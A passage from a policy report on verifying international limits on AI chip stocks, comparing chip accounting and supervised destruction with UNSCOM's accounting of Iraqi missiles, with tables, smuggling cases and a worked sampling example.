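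The proposals differ most in the smallest hidden stock they are meant to catch. Baker's cost estimates assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. Two years later, he and his co-authors were concerned with thousands of chips running for several months. The draft treaty sets its limit at 16 chips.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that training a model on scattered chips is less efficient, so a cheat would need more chips and would find it harder to evade a registry that covered most chips. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that the loss of efficiency will be minimal. If they are right, the account must include small data centres too.

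### Who holds the evidence

Most of the evidence that UNSCOM used has a counterpart for AI chips:

| Evidence in Iraq | Counterpart for AI chips | Who holds it | Who could see it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Scud supplier's delivery data | Sales records | Chip designers, server makers and distributors | The companies, and governments that can make them hand it over |
| Factory production records | Output of processors, memory and finished chips | Foundries, memory makers and packaging firms | Mostly the companies themselves |
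| Import papers | Export filings and licences | US government agencies | Those agencies, but not the public |
| Military inventories | Data-centre inventories | Owners and cloud providers | The owners, and the US government for some approved foreign sites |
| Purchases of growth media | Purchases of memory, silicon and electricity | Suppliers and power companies | Mostly the companies themselves |
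| Aerial photographs | Satellite images of buildings, heat and power lines | Governments and satellite companies | Governments, and anyone who buys commercial images |

The sales and production records are the most promising. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips but relies on foundries, factories that make processors to other companies' designs, to produce them. One foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Firms such as Dell and Super Micro then build the chips into servers.

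UNSCOM had one supplier's figures for the Scuds. Chip inspectors could compare figures from several companies, because TSMC knows how many processors it made for Nvidia, Nvidia knows how many chips it sold, and server makers know how many they installed. If Nvidia left 10,000 chips out of its figures, inspectors could find the gap by checking TSMC's records.

These companies would probably share the records only if a government required them to. Scher and colleagues want governments to collect several years of sales records and let foreign inspectors check limited samples. That would protect commercial secrets, but inspectors cannot work out an opening balance from a sample. They would also need the totals and a way to check them.

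The supplier also has to be independent of the party under inspection. The Soviet Union had no obvious reason to help Iraq hide Scuds, whereas Nvidia is an American company, and the United States would be a party to any serious agreement. Nvidia's records would be good evidence about chips in other countries, but China would have less reason to trust them about chips in the United States. TSMC could provide a second count, though China claims Taiwan and might not accept a Taiwanese company as neutral.

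### Labels, serial numbers and secret keys

Several parts of an AI chip could carry an identifier. The processor is a piece of silicon called a die, which the manufacturer seals in a package with memory. The package goes on a module or circuit board, which goes in a server that often holds eight processors.

These parts can be separated. If a technician moves a working module to another server, the first server's label stays behind, as does the old board's number if a repair shop moves the package to a new board. All the numbers can survive a simple resale, but only an identifier in the die or on its package would stay with the processor through both repairs. UNSCOM counted Scuds by their engines for much the same reason. The draft treaty calls for serial numbers without specifying which part should carry them, so two states could both comply and still produce registers that inspectors could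 not compare.

Labels are also easy to fake. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the alleged conspirators deceived inspectors by setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. UNSCOM had suspected Iraq of a similar trick with missile engines.

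Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to examine the equipment's labels and also test whether it works. A stronger test uses a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. Inspectors send the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspectors check that the signature belongs to the chip on their list. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key. However, a broken chip could not sign the message, and anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another device sign in its place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments.

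### Customs papers and resale

American exporters must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves. The Census Bureau, the customs service and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, can see these filings. BIS also has licence applications that list quantities and end users.

These records show how many chips an exporter has shipped to a buyer over time, so the United States has good evidence of the imports in a material balance. It has little evidence of how many chips buyers still have. Its general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs, except for approved foreign data centres called Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep logs and report twice a year.

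Records of where chips went are weakest after a resale. Some customers buy from Nvidia or a server maker, while others buy through a few large distributors, which sell to many small resellers around the world. Under American rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they knew it intended to divert them. The rules also apply to foreign resellers, but investigators may need another government's help to see their records.

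Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the paperwork for every chip is not feasible, and they rate the effectiveness of documentary checks as low. They give higher ratings to physical inspections and to asking a customer at short notice to send back particular chips, which nobody yet does for export controls. Such a request, like inspectors' random samples, would test whether the customer still had the chips on its list.

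### Limits from memory, silicon and electricity

Inspectors could use memory to set an upper limit on the number of chips, as UNSCOM tried to do with tails for the R-400 bombs. Suppose a chip needs six stacks of memory, and memory makers sold its manufacturer 2.4 million stacks. The manufacturer can have made at most 400,000 chips. If it declares 380,000, it has to explain the other 120,000 stacks, which could be spares, rejects or parts of 20,000 hidden chips.

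Silicon gives a looser limit, because factories make many processors on each silicon wafer and some are faulty. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers with 60 processors on each would make 600,000 processors. If 450,000 worked, the factory could declare only 400,000 and hide the other 50,000 by reporting them as rejects, just as Iraq could have used failed batches to account for its growth media. Baker suggests installing instruments on the machines to measure output directly. The factory would also need memory for the hidden processors, so inspectors could compare the silicon limit with the memory limit.

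Electricity limits how many chips a state can run, but not how many it can own, because chips in a warehouse use no power. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about seven megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think power use can help reveal sites of that size, but not sites that are much smaller.

### Smuggling cases and tracking in late 2026

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have already moved. A November 2025 report by Scher and Abecassis's group estimated that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Both could be right, because Nvidia was describing only the diversion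 that had been found.

The largest public case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. On 17 November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement about their investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that Commerce began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore police in June. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, though the government had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations.

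An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. At the price of an H100 that year, this would be about 64,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer and more expensive. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* also cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed.

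Whatever the outcome, the case shows the limits of a supplier's records. Nvidia could tell investigators what it had sold to Megaspeed, but they had to check in person where the chips were. Inspectors also need to know which companies have the same owner, because a buyer can divide its chips among subsidiaries.

Nvidia extended its own tracking in December 2025 by introducing Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers can use to monitor their chips. It later said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the millions in existence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas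 now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not said how it would penalise customers who refused.

In November 2026 Congress was considering whether to add the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, to the annual defence bill. The act would require exporters to check that advanced chips had not gone to forbidden destinations, using methods such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement.

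The signalling method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The method would fail if the smuggler had extracted the chip's key and used it in another device near the server. It also gives little information about chips in transit or storage.

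The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

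In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, points out a weakness in the inspection option. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. This matters because staging a false inventory, like the replica servers in the Super Micro case, takes time.

Even a strict version of the law would supply only part of a chip account. It covers chips that leave the United States, so China would learn nothing from it about chips that stay in the country.

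Authorities would also find it hard to tell why a chip had stopped responding. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that they would notice if a large number of chips stopped responding at once. But honest owners' chips also stop responding when they break down or go into storage. If 2 per cent of five million chips failed each year, 100,000 would stop responding for innocent reasons, as many as the lower estimate of the number smuggled into China. A smuggler who diverted chips gradually could pass them off as ordinary failures.

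### Where the comparison with Iraq breaks down

UNSCOM failed to account for two of 819 Scud missiles, or about 0.24 per cent. The same percentage of five million chips is about 12,000. By the draft treaty's figures, 12,000 H100s could reach its training limit in about a day. That limit was only slightly below the computing power developers had used to train models near the frontier in August 2025. A chip account would therefore need to be much more accurate than the Scud account, or the agreement would have to tolerate a hidden stock of about 12,000 chips.

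But a single missing chip is almost harmless, unlike a missing Scud, which could hit a city. Inspectors can tolerate thousands of small, unrelated errors if they can show that nobody has collected the missing chips for one purpose. That is easier to show if the chips have to be in one large building, which satellites can see, than if a developer can spread them across a hundred small ones.

Civilian ownership makes an account of AI chips messier but harder to falsify. Iraq's missiles belonged to one army under one government, whereas AI chips belong to companies, universities and public agencies. These owners will make many honest mistakes and have trade secrets to protect, but they also have invoices, tax records, insurers and employees. A government hiding a large stock might have to alter the records of several companies, some of them abroad, and keep many people quiet.

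Because AI chips are replaced quickly, the old, poorly documented stock in the opening balance would matter less each year. UNSCOM was still arguing in 1998 about bombs from the early 1980s, whereas AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. If production doubled every year and inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, after three years they would have tracked seven-eighths of all the chips ever made. An agreement that capped production, as the draft treaty allows, would slow this change. Replacement also creates a constant stream of discarded chips, and owners would have to account for every one.

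Domestic production makes the account harder, because no foreign supplier has a list of the AI chips that China makes itself. UNSCOM had the same difficulty with the seven missiles made in Iraq, but China could make chips in far larger numbers. The draft treaty would put monitors in chip factories and halt production wherever the monitors could not work. This would cover future output, but for chips already made, inspectors would depend on the producers' own records and on any memory or equipment the producers had bought abroad.

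The biggest political difference is that the Security Council could order Iraq, which had lost a war and was under sanctions, to admit inspectors, but nobody could order the United States or China to do so. Both countries would sit on the draft treaty's executive council, which would approve inspections of suspicious sites and make its "proactive" decisions by consensus. If the consensus rule covers these inspections, either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

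Yet states that join an agreement by choice have a reason to make their accounts believable, as South Africa did. Each would also have to accept the scrutiny it demanded of the other. Before anyone scrapped a chip to meet the limit, the states could agree on which records owners must keep. UNSCOM, by contrast, learned of Iraq's secret destruction only months after it happened.

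## Checking a claim that AI chips were destroyed

Once an agreement limiting AI chips is in force, its members can require owners to destroy chips in front of witnesses. For chips scrapped or lost before then, inspectors would have to rely on whatever records and remains survived, as UNSCOM did in Iraq. An owner who cannot document a disposal has broken a known rule only if the disposal took place under the agreement, so an owner with no records of an earlier one may have done nothing wrong.

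### Destruction after an agreement begins

Published proposals cover supervised destruction only briefly. Baker proposed that states send unwanted chips to "elimination facilities", which might recycle the metal. A state could keep chips it had reported as melted, so he suggested that inspectors and unattended cameras monitor a specified procedure. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid states to destroy AI chips without oversight. States would have to use approved methods and send the treaty's technical body a destruction certificate, and nobody could salvage or resell parts without permission. The draft leaves the details to an unwritten annex.

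Past arms control treaties give some reason to think that destruction can be verified. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, according to an American statement that Baker quotes. Scher and colleagues note that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have verifiably destroyed most of the 97 production facilities they declared.

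But governments can agree to destroy something and still disagree about how much of it must be destroyed. Baker reports that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile under the START I treaty. The same question arises for AI chips, because the processor, its memory and its circuit board can all be reused. If the rules required owners to break only the board, a repair shop could put the processor on a new one.

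A workable procedure could have six steps, some from published proposals and some inferred from what went wrong in Iraq:

| Step | What would happen | What it guards against | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The owner lists the chips by identifier and gives a date and place | Destruction that inspectors had no chance to attend | Adapted from the draft treaty's notice for moving chips |
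| Identity check | Inspectors test working chips and read the markings on broken ones | Substitution of fakes or worthless chips | Inferred from the dispute over Iraq's missile engines |
| Witnessed destruction | Inspectors watch, and cameras record | False reports of destruction | Published by Baker |
| Identifiable remains | Workers break the processor but keep the piece with its number | A pile of scrap that nobody can count | Inferred from Iraq's melted missile parts |
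| Retained samples | Each side keeps sealed pieces | Later disputes about what the owner destroyed | Inferred from the dispute over VX |
| Signed record | The owner and inspectors sign a list of identifiers, with the method, time and place | Accounts that change later | Published by Scher and colleagues as a certificate; the contents are inferred |

Owners would probably argue most about the method of destruction. Recycling firms commonly issue certificates of destruction for old computers, but their customers mostly want proof that nobody can recover the data. Fine shredding prevents recovery, but it also destroys the identifying numbers needed for accounting. This is less of a problem for AI chips because their high-speed memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so an owner could shred the storage drives and leave the processors in larger pieces.

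Owners will scrap a lot of broken chips, and these are the hardest to check because they cannot sign a message to prove their identity. An owner could put a working chip's label on a broken one, destroy the broken one in front of inspectors and keep the working one. To catch this, inspectors would need to read a number on the processor itself, which might require opening the package. They would also have to keep the chips in view or under seal from the identity check until they are shredded, so that the owner could not swap in other chips.

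The work should be manageable. If a party had a million chips and 2 per cent failed each year, it would have 20,000 a year to destroy, or four batches of 5,000. The draft treaty still counts dead chips as working ones, so under a cap on holdings, owners would have a good reason to hand them over promptly.

Baker suggests making states store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete, as an alternative to watching their destruction. This would save inspectors some work, but a chip that is obsolete because rivals have faster ones can still do as many operations a second as it did when new. Under a fixed limit on training, a few thousand old chips would be as useful to a cheat in ten years as they are now. They might be more useful, because Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data quickly raise what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing.

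Some chips will also break or disappear without notice. The draft treaty lets states move chips in an emergency and have inspectors verify the transfer afterwards. A similar rule could cover fires and floods if owners had to leave the wreckage in place until inspectors had seen it. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof enclosure that could add to these cases by making a chip destroy itself when someone interferes with it. An owner might trigger it by accident, or claim to have done so, and inspectors would need to examine the enclosure and the chip to tell which had happened.

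A theft leaves no wreckage for inspectors to examine, and Scher and Thiergart expect stolen chips to be hard to find. Inspectors should therefore record a chip reported stolen as missing, not destroyed, even if they believe the owner.

### Losses from before the agreement

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is one of the few proposals to mention mass losses of chips. It sets out how governments could check compliance with rules on training large AI models, partly through an international directory of who owns each chip. Owners would update the directory when they resold or damaged chips. In the "rare scenario" that one owner lost many chips or destroyed them beyond recognition, authorities could investigate whether the owner was lying, but the proposal does not describe how.

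Such cases might be rare once the directory was running, but they would be common at the start. Inspectors could look for several kinds of evidence, and a determined party could fake each of them:

| Evidence | What it could show | How a party could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure reports and warranty returns | The manufacturer recorded a particular chip as faulty on a particular date | Report working chips as faulty, or repair faulty ones later |
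| Recycler records | A recycling firm received a certain amount of scrap | Deliver other scrap, or use a recycler it controls |
| Power and facility data | A site stopped using as much electricity as the chips needed | Move the chips to another site |
| Remains | Someone broke particular chips | Buy broken chips elsewhere and relabel them |
| Interviews | Who removed the chips and where they went | Coach the witnesses |

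Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, power data and interviews to find chips that still exist. We infer from Iraq's case that these sources, along with warranty and recycling records, could also be used to test a claim that chips were destroyed.

Warranty records are promising because the two companies had opposite interests. The owner wanted a free replacement, and the manufacturer had a reason to check that the old chip was faulty. The records also date from before there was a cap to evade. But the manufacturer may have repaired the returned chip and sold it again, so inspectors would still have to trace what happened to it after its return. Chips that failed after the warranty expired may have left no record.

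A recycler's invoice may be genuine but provide little evidence, because recyclers can buy scrap by weight without listing its contents. Photographs of the load, recorded identifiers, or records of the recycler selling working processors from it would be more useful.

Power data could contradict a claim of destruction more easily than confirm it. If a party said it had scrapped 6,000 H100s at one site, inspectors would expect the site's demand to drop by about 4.2 megawatts, plus whatever the cooling had used. If demand stayed the same, that would count against the claim unless the owner had installed other equipment. A drop would show only that the chips had stopped running there. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that energy measurements may reveal only large violations, and that a state could mask a data centre's consumption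 or put the data centre inside a power plant.

A cheat could hide working chips and present broken ones as their remains, which could make broken chips valuable. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them and run them in secret. This would also leave fewer broken chips for faking remains.

Inspectors could interview many people besides the owner's managers. Scher and colleagues mention hardware vendors, data-centre operators and cooling technicians. A government could stop such people from approaching inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person. They also suggest financial rewards, citing an American programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at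 Merrill Lynch received $83 million in total. Rewards that large might persuade someone to reveal a hidden warehouse, though they would also attract false reports.

Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will make up for one another's weaknesses. That works best when different people control the evidence. A private firm would have trouble faking the records of a foreign manufacturer, an independent recycler and a power company. A government that owned the recycler and the power company and employed the witnesses could make all their evidence agree. Iraq's accounts of its biological weapons balanced in much the same way, because officials had calculated many of the figures from one another.

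Companies could make future disputes easier to settle by publishing hashes of their records now. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that AI developers publish hashes of their training records. The idea could be extended to chip owners, who could publish hashes of their monthly lists of scrapped chips. The hashes would reveal nothing about the owners' business, but owners could later use them to prove that they had not written the lists for the inspectors. This would have answered one of UNSCOM's recurring doubts, whether Iraq had composed its figures afterwards, although it would not show that the original list was true.

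### A worked example

Suppose a party joins an agreement and declares that it has acquired 1,000,000 chips, which the manufacturer's sales records confirm. The party still has 970,000 and says it destroyed the other 30,000 before the agreement, without witnesses. Inspectors identify 24,000 of the 30,000 from numbers on the remains. For the last 6,000, the party shows the inspectors a heap of shredded scrap.

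Suppose also that each chip weighs two kilograms with its circuit board, and that the scrap weighs the expected 12 tonnes. The party could have reached the same weight by shredding only 2,000 of the chips with eight tonnes of ordinary circuit boards, and kept the other 4,000 chips. UNSCOM had the same difficulty with Iraq's melted missile parts.

A laboratory might notice that the heap contained too little material from AI processors. The party could avoid this by shredding dead AI chips from repair shops, which would match in weight and composition. An honest party could also fail the test if its recycler had already removed the valuable metals and the heap weighed only ten tonnes.

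The 6,000 chips are only 0.6 per cent of the total, but if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform 2.4 × 10¹⁸ a second and would reach 10²⁵ in about 48 days. According to Wasil and colleagues, developers used about that much computing to train the most powerful systems of 2024.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed speed. Scher and colleagues assume an H100 using less precise arithmetic does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that speed, the 6,000 chips would need about 19 days. The draft treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, and the chips could reach that limit in under five days even at the slower speed.

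Inspectors would know the identifiers of the 6,000 missing chips as well as their weight, because they could take the sales list and remove the 970,000 chips still in use and the 24,000 identified remains. They could then ask the manufacturer about each missing chip. Suppose the manufacturer had recorded 2,500 of them as beyond repair before the party scrapped them. The other 3,500 would need about 83 days to do 10²⁵ operations. The records would therefore have reduced the worst case, but inspectors still wouldn't know what happened to any of the missing chips.

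Inspectors could also give the 6,000 numbers to manufacturers, repair shops and customs officers. If one of the chips turned up intact, the party's claim would be false. But the party could run the chips in an isolated building and never send one for repair, so even years without a sighting would not prove that it had destroyed them.

The 24,000 identified chips also need checking, because the party could have forged numbers or attached them to the wrong remains. Inspectors could check a random sample, as they would with a chip register, rather than send all 24,000 pieces to a laboratory. If 1 per cent of the identifications were false, the chance that 300 chosen at random were all true would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Checking 300 would therefore find at least one false identification about 95 per cent of the time. Baker uses the same formula to work out how many chips inspectors need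 to examine.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The inspectors choose at random, after the party has submitted its list.** A party that knew which entries they would check could make sure those were true.
- **The laboratory recognises every false entry it examines.** If it recognised only half, the chance of finding one would fall to 78 per cent.
- **At least 1 per cent of the entries are false.** If only 0.1 per cent were, the chance would be 26 per cent.
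- **Each entry covers one chip.** If a party listed its chips in 1,000 batches and falsified one large batch, a sample of 300 batches would include it only 30 per cent of the time.

Even if the sample were clean, nearly 1 per cent of the 24,000 entries, or almost 240, could still be false. Inspectors also could not use this method to check the 6,000 shredded chips. They could choose 300 of the chips' numbers at random, but they would have no remains to compare them with.

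### Choosing rules before the first declaration

Even if inspectors reported all of this accurately, governments could still disagree about whether 6,000 chips mattered. Governments would find it easier to agree on how many missing chips would matter before anyone knew whose were missing.

The parties could start by stating how large a gap would matter. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is a precedent. According to Baker, the agency designed its safeguards to detect diversions of that size, and the amounts of nuclear material that went astray in Yugoslavia and South Korea were far smaller. For chips, the threshold could depend on how long a hidden stock would take to do something dangerous. If the parties wanted to be sure that no hidden stock could do 10²⁵ operations within a year, the largest tolerable gap would be about 790 chips at the speed in the example, or 0.08 per cent of the party's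 million chips.

The limit would have to cover every way chips could go missing. Baker notes that small tolerances can add up to a large one. If inspectors tolerated 790 chips missing through false destruction claims, another 790 in transit and another 790 at the factory, a party could collect 2,370 without exceeding any single limit.

A cheat could also use a published limit to work out how many chips it could safely hide. This is a serious objection, but the parties would tolerate some gap whether or not they published a limit, because no account of a million chips would be perfect. Inspectors could reduce the risk by continuing to investigate small gaps when other evidence made them suspicious. The limit would become outdated as chips and algorithms improved. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change some thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would create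 a security risk. After that, the change would need the executive council's approval. The parties could apply the same rule to the limit on the gap.

The draft treaty already bans unsupervised disposal. The main advantage of the ban is that inspectors could act without proving that an owner had kept chips. If a party secretly destroyed 6,000 chips after the start date, the destruction would itself be a violation. The ban would not stop a government willing to break it, as Iraq did, and it would burden many owners who had no intention of cheating. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* cautions that very strict verification may make states less likely to comply. Exempting owners who have only a handful of chips would help, provided that nobody could collect the exempted chips.

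Iraq's experience is the main argument for an initial amnesty. Once Iraq had made false declarations, every correction exposed an earlier lie, and UNSCOM understandably grew more suspicious each time. A chip agreement could give parties perhaps six months to correct their first declarations without penalty. Honest owners would need the amnesty too, because many would discover old purchases or disposals only once they started looking.

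A dishonest party could use the same six months to find out what inspectors knew and adjust its account to fit. Inspectors could make this harder by withholding their sales records and photographs until the period ended, much as UNSCOM asked about Iraq's launchers before showing its photographs.

Smuggled chips would be harder for an amnesty to cover, because their owners would have little reason to declare them if doing so exposed the sellers to prosecution. The amnesty might therefore have to cover how owners got the chips as well as their failure to declare them, and American prosecutors would probably object. The draft treaty proposal suggests paying owners to bring chips into monitored sites, which could give them a financial reason to come forward but would not remove their fear of arrest.

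Inspectors could also grade their confidence in each part of an account. Harack and colleagues list how certain inspectors must be as one of the political choices in verification, and UNSCOM's three grades for chemical weapons are one possible model for expressing that certainty. In the example, inspectors could report 24,000 chips as identified from remains, 2,500 as supported by the manufacturer's failure records, and 3,500 as unsupported, which would be more useful than a single verdict on all 30,000.

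Governments might take "unsupported" to mean "hidden", as American officials did with some of Iraq's missing weapons. Inspectors should therefore report separately on how well the evidence supports the claim and whether anything suggests that the chips still exist. They might write that they could not confirm the destruction of the 3,500 chips but had found no sign that the chips still existed. Governments would still have to decide how to respond, though some would prefer to leave that decision to inspectors.

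Finally, the parties could agree on what happens when a gap remains but nobody has proved a violation. Wasil and colleagues leave proportionate responses to future work. The draft treaty has one such measure for a different problem. If the technical body cannot be sure that chips are not doing prohibited work, their owner has to switch them off, and inspectors verify that they stay off. The treaty also has a dispute process meant to keep states from taking unnecessary "Protective Actions", which could include disabling a violator's chips.

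A similar rule could count missing chips as working, as the draft treaty does with broken chips until someone certifies their destruction. The party in the example would have 6,000 fewer chips available under its cap until it explained the missing ones. The rule could also follow the Amorim panel's advice on Iraq, that inspectors should monitor a state more intrusively the more questions it leaves open. The party would then have to accept more visits and more checks of its power use.

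An honest party with poor records would unfairly have its allowance reduced for chips it no longer had, though this is much milder than the sanctions Iraq faced over its unresolved questions. The reduction might not deter a dishonest party. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000 each, giving up the use of 6,000 chips would cost around $190 million, and a government that wanted a secret training run might gladly pay that. The extra inspections would be a stronger deterrent, but only if they were automatic. If each one needed the suspected party's consent, that party could accept the smaller allowance and refuse the inspections.
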